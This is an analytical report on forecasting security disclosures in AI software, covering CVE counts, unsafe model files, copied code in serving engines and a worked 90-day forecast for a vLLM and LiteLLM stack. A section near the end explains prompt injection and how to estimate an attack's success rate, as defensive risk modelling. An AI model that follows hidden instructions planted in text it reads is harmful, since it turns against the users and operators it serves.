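The size of the tree affects which forecasts are useful. The table assumes 11,508 packages, independent disclosures and three invented average rates.

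| Disclosures per package per year | Expected disclosures in 90 days | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 14 | nearly 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 0.00005 | 0.14 | 13% |

At the highest rate, a disclosure somewhere in the tree is practically certain every quarter, so the team needs to forecast how many to expect, not whether one will happen. Nobody could tell a rate of 0.005 from 0.0005 using one package's record, but across the tree the first means about 58 disclosures a year and the second about six. A team can check the average against last quarter's alerts for its own tree and make separate forecasts for the few components that outsiders can reach.

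### Conflicting counts of AI vulnerabilities

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 in 2025. TrendAI, the AI security arm of Trend Micro, produced the count by searching 330,239 CVE entries for keywords and having a language model check the matches. By this count, AI-related CVEs grew by 34.6% in 2025, about twice as fast as CVEs overall.

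Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 vulnerabilities for the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as in the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 for the earlier quarter, whereas TrendAI's count for 2025 averages 532 a quarter, so the two companies must be counting different things.

The largest difference between TrendAI's count and Kaspersky's is probably hardware. Just over half of TrendAI's 6,086 CVEs concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, a category that includes Nvidia's drivers. These drivers also run on ordinary desktop computers, so many of the flaws would exist without AI. Kaspersky counts flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins with similar functions. It draws on GitHub advisories and a Russian government database as well as CVE.

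Hardware can't explain the whole gap, though. TrendAI's category for language-model tools and applications has 756 CVEs for 2025, an average of 189 a quarter, which is still twice Kaspersky's implied figure. Kaspersky may include fewer products, or the last quarter of 2025 may have been unusually quiet.

Expel, a security monitoring company, counts by product instead and tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. Even the count for a single product can be uncertain. Expel lists 82 CVEs for LangChain in its table but 55 in its text. For the AI agent OpenClaw, the two figures are 102 and 96, while Greg Kroah-Hartman's list has 495 for the first half of 2026 alone. Expel also includes a CVE for Trivy, the compromised security scanner, among the three most important for LiteLLM. Including it makes sense for someone defending LiteLLM but would be a mistake in a count of flaws in LiteLLM's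 code.

General growth in CVE disclosures can't fully explain the tenfold increase in Kaspersky's count. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that total monthly disclosures doubled in 2026. OpenClaw alone had more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter, but even if Kaspersky's 935 includes all of them, the rest is still nearly eight times the figure for the end of 2025.

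The number of critical vulnerabilities in AI software grew more slowly than the total. Kaspersky counted 119 in the second quarter of 2026, almost five times the number at the end of 2025, but their share fell from about a quarter to an eighth. Kaspersky's data for all software show a smaller gap. In the third quarter of 2026, the total was 2.9 times that of a year earlier and the number of critical vulnerabilities was 2.5 times as high, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). A team that scaled its emergency cover with the total would have overestimated the increase in critical vulnerabilities.

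A single audit can also change a whole year's count. TrendAI's total rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, which Girnus and colleagues attribute to Google's audit of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. They call the spike artificial, but the count kept rising, to 569 in 2022 and 692 in 2023, so either the auditing continued or other disclosures replaced those from the audit.

Girnus and colleagues forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs for 2026, including 350 to 550 for AI agents. OpenClaw alone had 495 CVEs by the end of June, close to the top of the range for agents. The forecast used data up to January, when OpenClaw was only a few months old.

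Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI CVEs it tracks, compared with the 1.4% that VulnCheck reported for vulnerabilities in general. The difference doesn't show that attackers exploit AI software more often, because Expel counts high EPSS scores and published demonstrations as evidence, as well as real attacks.

None of these totals is enough to calculate a component's disclosure rate, because the calculation also requires the exposure time of products that had no CVEs. A team can avoid most of the definition problems by listing the packages it runs and counting the advisories for those packages.

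### Ordinary flaws in language-model packages

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied the kinds of flaws people disclose in these packages. They searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "vllm", and found 295 advisories for 133 packages. They then read each package's documentation and found that language models were central to the purpose of 84 packages, which had 226 of the advisories. Another 16 packages, such as databases that AI systems often use, had 34. The other 35 advisories, or 12%, concerned packages with little connection to language models, so a count based only on keywords would have been too high. The search could also have missed advisories for AI packages that used none of the terms.

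The most common weaknesses were familiar ones:

| Weakness | Advisories |
| --- | --- |
| Code injection | 24 |
| Command injection | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading stored data in a way that can run hidden instructions) | 22 |
| Operating-system command injection | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting (running hostile code in a visitor's browser) | 19 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 18 |

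Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding weakness specific to language models. Their method would have had trouble finding one, because advisories describe defects in code and the labels come from an existing list of weaknesses. But other data are consistent with their finding. Cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialization also lead TrendAI's ranking, although only 664 of its 6,086 CVEs have a label. The most common known problems in Kaspersky's data were poor access control, faulty authentication and injection.

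This is good news for anyone who wants to borrow methods from ordinary software. If the flaws are of the same kinds, people probably find them with similar tools, and maintainers can usually fix them with a new release. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when Shifat and colleagues collected them, which is close to the 17% of npm flaws that had none at publication. (The two figures use different dates, so the agreement may be partly luck.)

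Borrowing the rate itself is much riskier, because similar flaws can become known at very different speeds. The advisory study doesn't provide a rate for AI packages either, since it includes only packages that had an advisory. The 84 language-model packages averaged 2.5 advisories each a year. If only those 84 out of 1,000 such packages had advisories, the average for the whole group would be 0.21 a year, and out of 10,000 it would be 0.02.

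A reasonable compromise is to borrow general patterns from ordinary software, such as how much disclosure rates vary between packages and how often disclosures arrive in batches, but to estimate the average rate from AI packages. That estimate would use recent advisories for AI packages with similar users and network exposure, and would include packages that had no advisories. Nobody seems to have tested whether this approach gives calibrated forecasts.

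### Model files without versions or advisories

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, displays warnings from scanners that look for dangerous files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code and applications for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Number |
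| --- | --- |
| Flagged models named in GitHub code | 3,757 |
| GitHub repositories naming at least one | 5,040 |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged model | 419 |
| Applications on Hugging Face naming at least one | 1,239 |

Many of these references may be harmless. The model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing, and a name in a file doesn't prove that a program loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined the code around 289 of the models and found 533 places where it loaded a model in a way that could run hidden instructions. The loading function offered no safeguard in 272 of these places, and the code left out or disabled an available safeguard in the other 261. Some of the omissions may be safe, because PyTorch has applied its main safeguard by default since version 2.6.

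These data describe how far flagged models had spread, but they are unsuitable for time-to-event models, which need several things that model files lack.

| What the model needs | Python package | Model file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A start for the clock | Release date of a numbered version | Upload date, which copies and converted files may not keep |
| A list of what is at risk | Range of affected versions | A warning on one repository, though copies may share the flaw |
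| A single record of the event | CVE or GitHub advisory | A scanner's warning |
| An end date | First release without the flaw | A replacement file, while old copies stay in use |

Hugging Face lets developers request an exact revision of a model, but a revision number doesn't identify other models with the same flaw. One flagged text classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, and only four of them had moved to safetensors, a file format that can't carry hidden instructions. Others kept the older format, and nobody had scanned most of them. Developers can also merge several models into one, so a model may inherit a problem from any of several parents.

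Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models. These would help people find affected copies, but the date of a scanner's warning would still be a poor event date, because a new scanner rule could flag 1,000 old models on the same day. This would appear in a hazard model as a sudden wave of failures.

Forecasting doesn't suit many model files, because a file with hidden instructions is dangerous from the day someone uploads it, and a downloaded copy doesn't change with age. A team can instead scan the file or accept only the safetensors format. Scanners can miss well-hidden instructions, which leaves some probability that a scanned file is already unsafe. The team can still forecast disclosures in the usual way for the program that loads the file, because that program has numbered versions and advisories.

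### Short histories and frequent releases

Many AI components are too new to have an informative record. Girnus and colleagues counted 102 CVEs for MCP servers, which connect AI models to outside tools, and 95 of them appeared in 2025. Pooling helps, but the estimate then comes almost entirely from the comparison group. In the earlier pooling example, a new component had a 6% chance of a disclosure in 90 days, and six months without a disclosure lowers that only to about 5%.

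Many AI agents were also young while AI tools for finding flaws were improving. If disclosures about these agents rise, forecasters can't tell from the records how much of the rise comes from the agents' age and how much from better searching. No statistical model can separate the two effects when every component reaches the same age in the same month. Forecasters could use older packages to estimate the effect of better searching, but only if researchers' interest in those packages grew at a similar pace to their interest in agents. Otherwise, they have to wait for data on agents released in later years.

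Frequent releases are easier to deal with, because the clock doesn't have to restart with each version. An analyst can estimate one rate for a whole serving engine and multiply it by the share of disclosures that affect the version in use:

rate for version v = engine's disclosure rate × share of disclosures affecting v

Suppose an engine has ten disclosures a year, eight of them for flaws already present in last year's release. Someone still using that release should expect eight new disclosures a year to affect it, on top of the known flaws that later releases have fixed. Existing advisories are enough to fit this model, though more reliable lists of affected versions would improve it.

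### Copied code in serving engines

In November 2025 the security company Oligo described a group of flaws it called ShadowMQ. Several serving engines used the same unsafe method to read messages between their own processes, and Oligo traced the problem to developers copying code from one project to another. One file in the SGLang engine carried a note that its code came from vLLM. Meta's Llama Stack received a CVE for the flaw in 2024, and vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server received theirs in 2025.

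Package managers don't record this kind of copying, so two engines can share a flaw even though neither appears in the other's dependency tree. The four CVEs also make one copied mistake look like four separate events. A pooled model would then produce a higher estimate for every serving engine, including those that never used the code.

A model that accounts for copied code would instead raise the forecast for particular engines after the first disclosure. Suppose a team's engine normally has a 10% chance of a disclosure in the next 90 days. Someone then discloses a flaw in a rival engine. The team thinks there is a 30% chance that its own engine contains the same code and, if it does, a 60% chance that someone would disclose the flaw within 90 days.

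| What the team knows about its engine | Chance of a disclosure in 90 days |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about copying | 26% |
| It contains the copied code | 64% |
| It does not contain the copied code | 10% |

Changing the model raises the forecast from 10% to 26%, but looking at the code is more useful. The team can then see which of the other two rows applies and, if the flaw is there, report it or block access to it without waiting for a disclosure. A public record of copied code would let forecasters check many engines at once.

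### Prompt injection and changes in behaviour

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Shifat and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 advisories by risk, and 18 involved prompt injection. Thirteen of those 18 also described a problem in the surrounding software, such as passing the model's output to a command line without checking it or giving the model too much authority. Maintainers can fix those problems in a release with a definite date. The model may still follow hidden instructions afterwards, but it can do less damage.

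Similarly, Expel tracks 50 CVEs for Anthropic's Claude and attributes all of the exposure to the tools that let the model act, such as the coding agent Claude Code. Time-to-event models can therefore handle many disclosures that involve prompt injection, as long as the event is a flaw in the software around the model.

The model's own susceptibility to attack exists from the first day, and a new defence usually makes attacks less likely to succeed without stopping them all. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, by Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), gives some idea of how rarely developers report a remedy. In 753 sampled posts about the security of AI projects, it recorded 241 issues with models and data but only 39 solutions, compared with 339 issues and 289 solutions for external tools and packages. The solutions aren't matched to individual issues, so these figures are not repair rates, but the difference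 is large.

For this kind of weakness, a forecaster should replace the time to disclosure with the chance that an attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that halves p lowers this to 39%. At m attempts a day, the hazard is about p × m per day, so the team can still forecast the next quarter.

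Public records seldom include the numbers of attempted and successful attacks. A team can estimate p by attacking its own system, but it has to repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. Real attackers also learn from failures, so a success rate measured with a fixed set of attacks may be too low.

A hosted model can change without the customer doing anything. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4 answered questions about prime numbers correctly 84% of the time, but only 51% of the time three months later. Some providers offer dated versions until they withdraw them, so Cesarano and Monperrus overgeneralize when they argue that customers can't return to an earlier model because no version selector exists. A drop in accuracy doesn't get a CVE and may not appear in the provider's incident history. A customer can create the missing record by running the same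 test questions every day and setting in advance the score that counts as a failure. The customer can then use ordinary time-to-event methods, but will need months of results to estimate a failure rate.

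## A worked forecast for a language-model serving stack

Suppose a company serves a downloaded language model to its customers through the LiteLLM gateway, using LangChain, vLLM, Transformers and PyTorch. On 1 December 2026, the company wants to know the probability of at least one high or critical disclosure in this stack in the 90 days ending 28 February 2027.

### A year of events

The record covers 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026. An event is a day on which someone first discloses at least one high or critical flaw in a component, so advisories published for a component on the same day count once. A flaw qualifies if it has a high or critical rating in any of its public records. Hijacked releases don't count, although GitHub published a critical advisory for the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026).

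| Component | Events with a known date | Assumed events | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | 1 December; 8, 21 and 27 January; 2 February; 9 and 26 March; 28 May; 22 June; 6 July | 5 | 15 |
| LiteLLM | 3, 20 and 21 April; 6 May; late May; 21 June; 23 July | 3 | 10 |
| Transformers | 7 April | 5 | 6 |
| LangChain | none | 4 | 4 |
| PyTorch | 27 January; 22 March | 0 | 2 |

Most of the vLLM dates come from *vllm — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a list of CVE entries that ends on 6 July. It gives 20 June for one flaw, but GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) gives 8 January for the advisory on the same flaw, so the table uses the January date. The 28 May event appears only in another list, *VLLM*. By 4 November, the security company Corgea had listed 11 more high or critical flaws without dates. Their CVE numbers fall into five clusters. The table counts each cluster as one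 event, which is an assumption.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *LiteLLM Security* lists eight advisories from five dates in April and May. stack.watch's *Litellm Litellm* lists ten vulnerabilities for 2026, all published on 21 June and two of them rated high severity, but it includes none of those eight. A team that relied on either list alone would miss most of the record. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026) adds a flaw recorded on 23 July. The three events after that are assumed, at a pace slightly below that of the previous eight months.

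The assumed events for Transformers and LangChain are real flaws whose dates are uncertain. Corgea's *transformers* lists four such flaws with 2026 numbers, which count as separate events in the table. It also lists eight with nearly consecutive 2025 numbers, which count as one event in December 2025. LangChain's four flaws count separately, though one has a 2025 number and may have become public just before the window opened.

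In all, 20 of the 37 events have a known date and 17 rest on assumptions.

### Pooled rates and the stack's probability

The estimate for the comparison group starts from the earlier average of 2.5 advisories a year for language-model packages with at least one advisory. Shifat and colleagues found that 100 of the 162 Python advisories in their data were high or critical, which suggests about 1.5 such advisories a year per package. Assuming that a third of comparable packages had no advisories lowers the average to 1.0, and assuming that disclosure rates have doubled since then raises it to 2.

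The forecast uses a gamma distribution with that mean, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 years. The small b gives the group only as much weight as three months of a component's own record. Under this distribution, about 1% of packages would have 15 or more events in a year, a plausible count for software as closely examined as vLLM.

With one year of observation, the earlier formula gives a pooled rate of (0.5 + events)/1.25 per year. The chance of at least one event in 90 days (0.247 years) is then 1 − (1.25/1.497)^(0.5 + events).

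| Component | Pooled rate per year | Expected events in 90 days | Share of total | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | 15.5/1.25 = 12.4 | 3.1 | 39% | 94% |
| LiteLLM | 10.5/1.25 = 8.4 | 2.1 | 27% | 85% |
| Transformers | 6.5/1.25 = 5.2 | 1.3 | 16% | 69% |
| LangChain | 4.5/1.25 = 3.6 | 0.9 | 11% | 56% |
| PyTorch | 2.5/1.25 = 2.0 | 0.5 | 6% | 36% |
| Whole stack | 31.6 | 7.8 | 100% | 99.9% |

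If the components are independent, the chance of no event in any of them is 0.061 × 0.151 × 0.310 × 0.445 × 0.638, or about 0.0008. The chance of at least one event, which the company asked about, is therefore 99.9%.

A disclosure is nearly certain, so the useful forecast is how many events to expect, in which components, and how many will affect code the company runs. The model's expected count is 7.8 events, with a 90% range of 3 to 13, and about two-thirds should be in vLLM or LiteLLM.

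### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | Expected events in 90 days | 90% range | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.8 | 3–13 | 99.9% |
| Comparison group averages 0.2 events a year | 7.3 | 3–13 | 99.9% |
| Comparison group averages 7.4 events a year | 9.1 | 4–15 | over 99.9% |
| Comparison group counts as two years of record | 4.7 | 1–9 | 98.9% |
| 24-month window | 5.9 | 2–10 | 99.6% |
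| Search effort doubles | 13.4 | 7–21 | over 99.9% |
| Shared factor halves all rates or raises them by half | 7.8 | 1–17 | 98.8% |

The comparison group's average has little effect on the stack's forecast, because most of the components have plenty of events of their own. It matters more for PyTorch, whose chance of an event is 31% with one of the table's two averages and 50% with the other. The weight given to the group has a larger effect on the stack's forecast. Counting the group as two years of record cuts that forecast by 40%, but this assumes that comparable packages have similar rates. vLLM's record is strong evidence against that assumption, because a group with so little variation would produce a package with 15 events in a year less than one time in 50,000.

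The longer window lowers the forecast because the previous year was quieter, with about 14 events (several assumed). LiteLLM went from one event to ten. For Transformers, Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for transformers in pypi* lists no advisories rated above moderate in the year to December 2025, although another record rates one of those flaws high. Conditions have changed so much that the recent year is probably the better guide, despite its assumed events. Without the eight events assumed for vLLM and LiteLLM after July, the expected number would fall from 7.8 to 6.2.

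Doubling the search effort changes the expected number of events most. The earlier exponent of 0.78 gives a factor of 2^0.78 = 1.72, which depletion in the stock model would reduce only slightly over a single quarter. More searching is plausible for LiteLLM, which started a bug bounty while an outside firm continued to audit its code. But the resulting forecast of 13.4 events may be too high, because maintainers may publish more advisories at a time, which would not add events.

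In the shared-factor row, all five rates are either half or one and a half times their estimates, with equal probability. The rates might move together if a new AI model made flaws in all five components easier to find, or if GitHub fell behind in reviewing advisories. The expected number of events stays at 7.8, but the chance of more than 12 rises from 7% to 20%. Search effort should therefore matter most to a team that plans for the average, but a team that plans for bad quarters should also allow for changes that affect all five rates.

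### Flaws that affect the deployment

Many high-rated flaws can harm only deployments that use a particular feature. Suppose the company serves one text-only model that it has checked, and has turned off vLLM's optional features. The published titles and descriptions are detailed enough to judge whether nine of the ten dated vLLM events could affect this deployment.

| Condition for the flaw to matter | vLLM events |
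| --- | --- |
| The team loads an untrusted model or its code | 3 |
| The server accepts images or video | 3 |
| Users can submit text already converted to numbers | 1 |
| Speculative decoding, a method for faster output, is on | 1 |
| The server relies on vLLM's own API key | 1 |

Only the last condition applies to the company. It concerns 22 June, when one of several flaws let outsiders use the server without the key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, for example, describes a flaw that crashes the whole service, but only through speculative decoding.

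LiteLLM's record is similar if only the company's own program holds a key and the optional login and tool features are off. Exploiting the critical flaw of 3 April required a setting that is off by default, and exploiting the high-rated flaws published with it required a valid key. Of the seven dated events, only the one on 20 April clearly applies to this setup, because it included an SQL injection flaw that let anyone who could send a request read the gateway's database.

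With only one relevant event in nine and one in seven, the two records are too small to give reliable probabilities directly. Adding one relevant and one irrelevant event to each record, a simple form of the pooling described earlier for proportions, gives 18% and 22%, so the forecast uses about 20% for both. It uses an assumed 10% for the other three components, because most of their flaws can be exploited only through a malicious model file or when a particular function is used.

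The expected number of relevant events is then 3.1 × 0.2 + 2.1 × 0.2 + 2.7 × 0.1, or about 1.3, and the chance of at least one is 72%. Unlike 99.9%, this probability is low enough to affect a decision.

### Paying for standby cover

The company normally updates its components once a month. It is considering paying an engineer to be on standby to test and install urgent updates the same day. Suppose standby costs $15,000 a quarter and saves an average of $20,000 each time a relevant flaw appears. Both figures are invented. Standby is worth paying for if the company expects more than 15,000/20,000 = 0.75 relevant flaws to appear in the quarter.

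| Situation | Relevant events expected in 90 days | Buy standby? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main forecast | 1.3 | Yes |
| Search effort doubles | 2.2 | Yes |
| 24-month window | 1.0 | Yes |
| Comparison group counts as two years of record | 0.74 | Just below break-even |
| Observed shares of 1 in 9 and 1 in 7, and none for the other three | 0.64 | No |
| Server accepts images and video, and outside users hold gateway keys | 2.6 | Yes |

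The main forecast favours standby, but the margin depends more on the share of relevant flaws than on the window. Before spending $15,000, the company should therefore check which of the past year's advisories applied to its own configuration. This would take a few days and could change the decision. The check would also show which features cause the most urgent updates. Accepting images and video and giving outside users keys roughly doubles the expected number, so a company that doesn't need those features could save money by turning them off.

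The calculation treats all relevant flaws as equally serious, so it gives more weight to vLLM, which has more of them. But LiteLLM has the worse record of exploitation. By June 2026, two of its flaws were in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Radical Notion's *berriai litellm Vulnerabilities*, while Radical Notion's *vllm-project vllm Vulnerabilities* lists none among vLLM's 37. LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw entered the catalogue on 8 May, according to Intruder, 18 days after the advisory. A company that updated once a month on an arbitrary date would have had a 40% chance of still running the vulnerable version when CISA listed it. If the company can update only one component quickly, it should choose LiteLLM, the gateway, which also holds the keys to the company's other model providers.

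### Scoring the forecast

The company should write down the rules before the quarter begins, because the records can be read in more than one way. One vLLM flaw with a 2025 CVE number appears in the Python advisory database with a publication date of 7 July 2026 (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026)). Counting by that date would put an old flaw in the wrong year. Severity ratings also conflict, as with CVE-2026-1839 in Transformers, which Corgea lists as medium in one record and high in another.

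The following rules match the way the forecast counted past events:

- The components are the Python packages torch, transformers, vllm, litellm, langchain and langchain-core, with the last two counted together. The list stays the same even if the company replaces one.
- The date of a flaw is the earliest date in GitHub's advisory, the project's own advisory or the CVE entry. A new identifier for an old flaw doesn't create an event.
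- A flaw counts if any of those three records rates it high or critical on 30 March 2027, which leaves 30 days for late entries and ratings.
- Hijacked releases, withdrawn advisories and duplicates don't count.
- The company separately records whether each event applied to its configuration, and makes that judgement before it knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

The baseline forecast uses last year's rate. The 37 events in 365 days give a Poisson distribution with a mean of 9.1 events for the quarter. The company can compare the two forecasts of the total by CRPS and the forecasts for each component by Brier score.

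If 14 or more events occur in one quarter, the count will be outside the 90% range, and the company should check whether searching or cataloguing has changed. Almost any other count will be compatible with both forecasts. Quarterly counts vary by about three around their average, so it would take about 40 quarters to tell an average of 7.8 from one of 9.1. The 99.9% forecast of at least one event is not worth scoring, because even if the true chance were 95%, the company would wait an average of five years for the first quarter without an event.

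Poor calibration is easier to detect when it is severe. If a 90% range really contained only 60% of outcomes, 12 quarters of data would usually be enough to detect the problem. The company could reject the forecast if outcomes fell outside the range in four or more quarters. That would happen 77% of the time with the bad forecast but only 3% of the time with a calibrated one.

If the company gives yes-or-no events a probability near 70%, as it does for Transformers, but they really happen 50% of the time, it would need about 44 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. If they happen 60% of the time, it would need about 170. This stack provides only one forecast near 70% each quarter, so collecting 44 would take 11 years. The company could instead forecast 50 components each quarter, including some it doesn't use, and group the results by probability. Those forecasts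 would not be fully independent, because one wave of searching could affect many components in the same quarter. The company would therefore still need results from several quarters, however many components it added.
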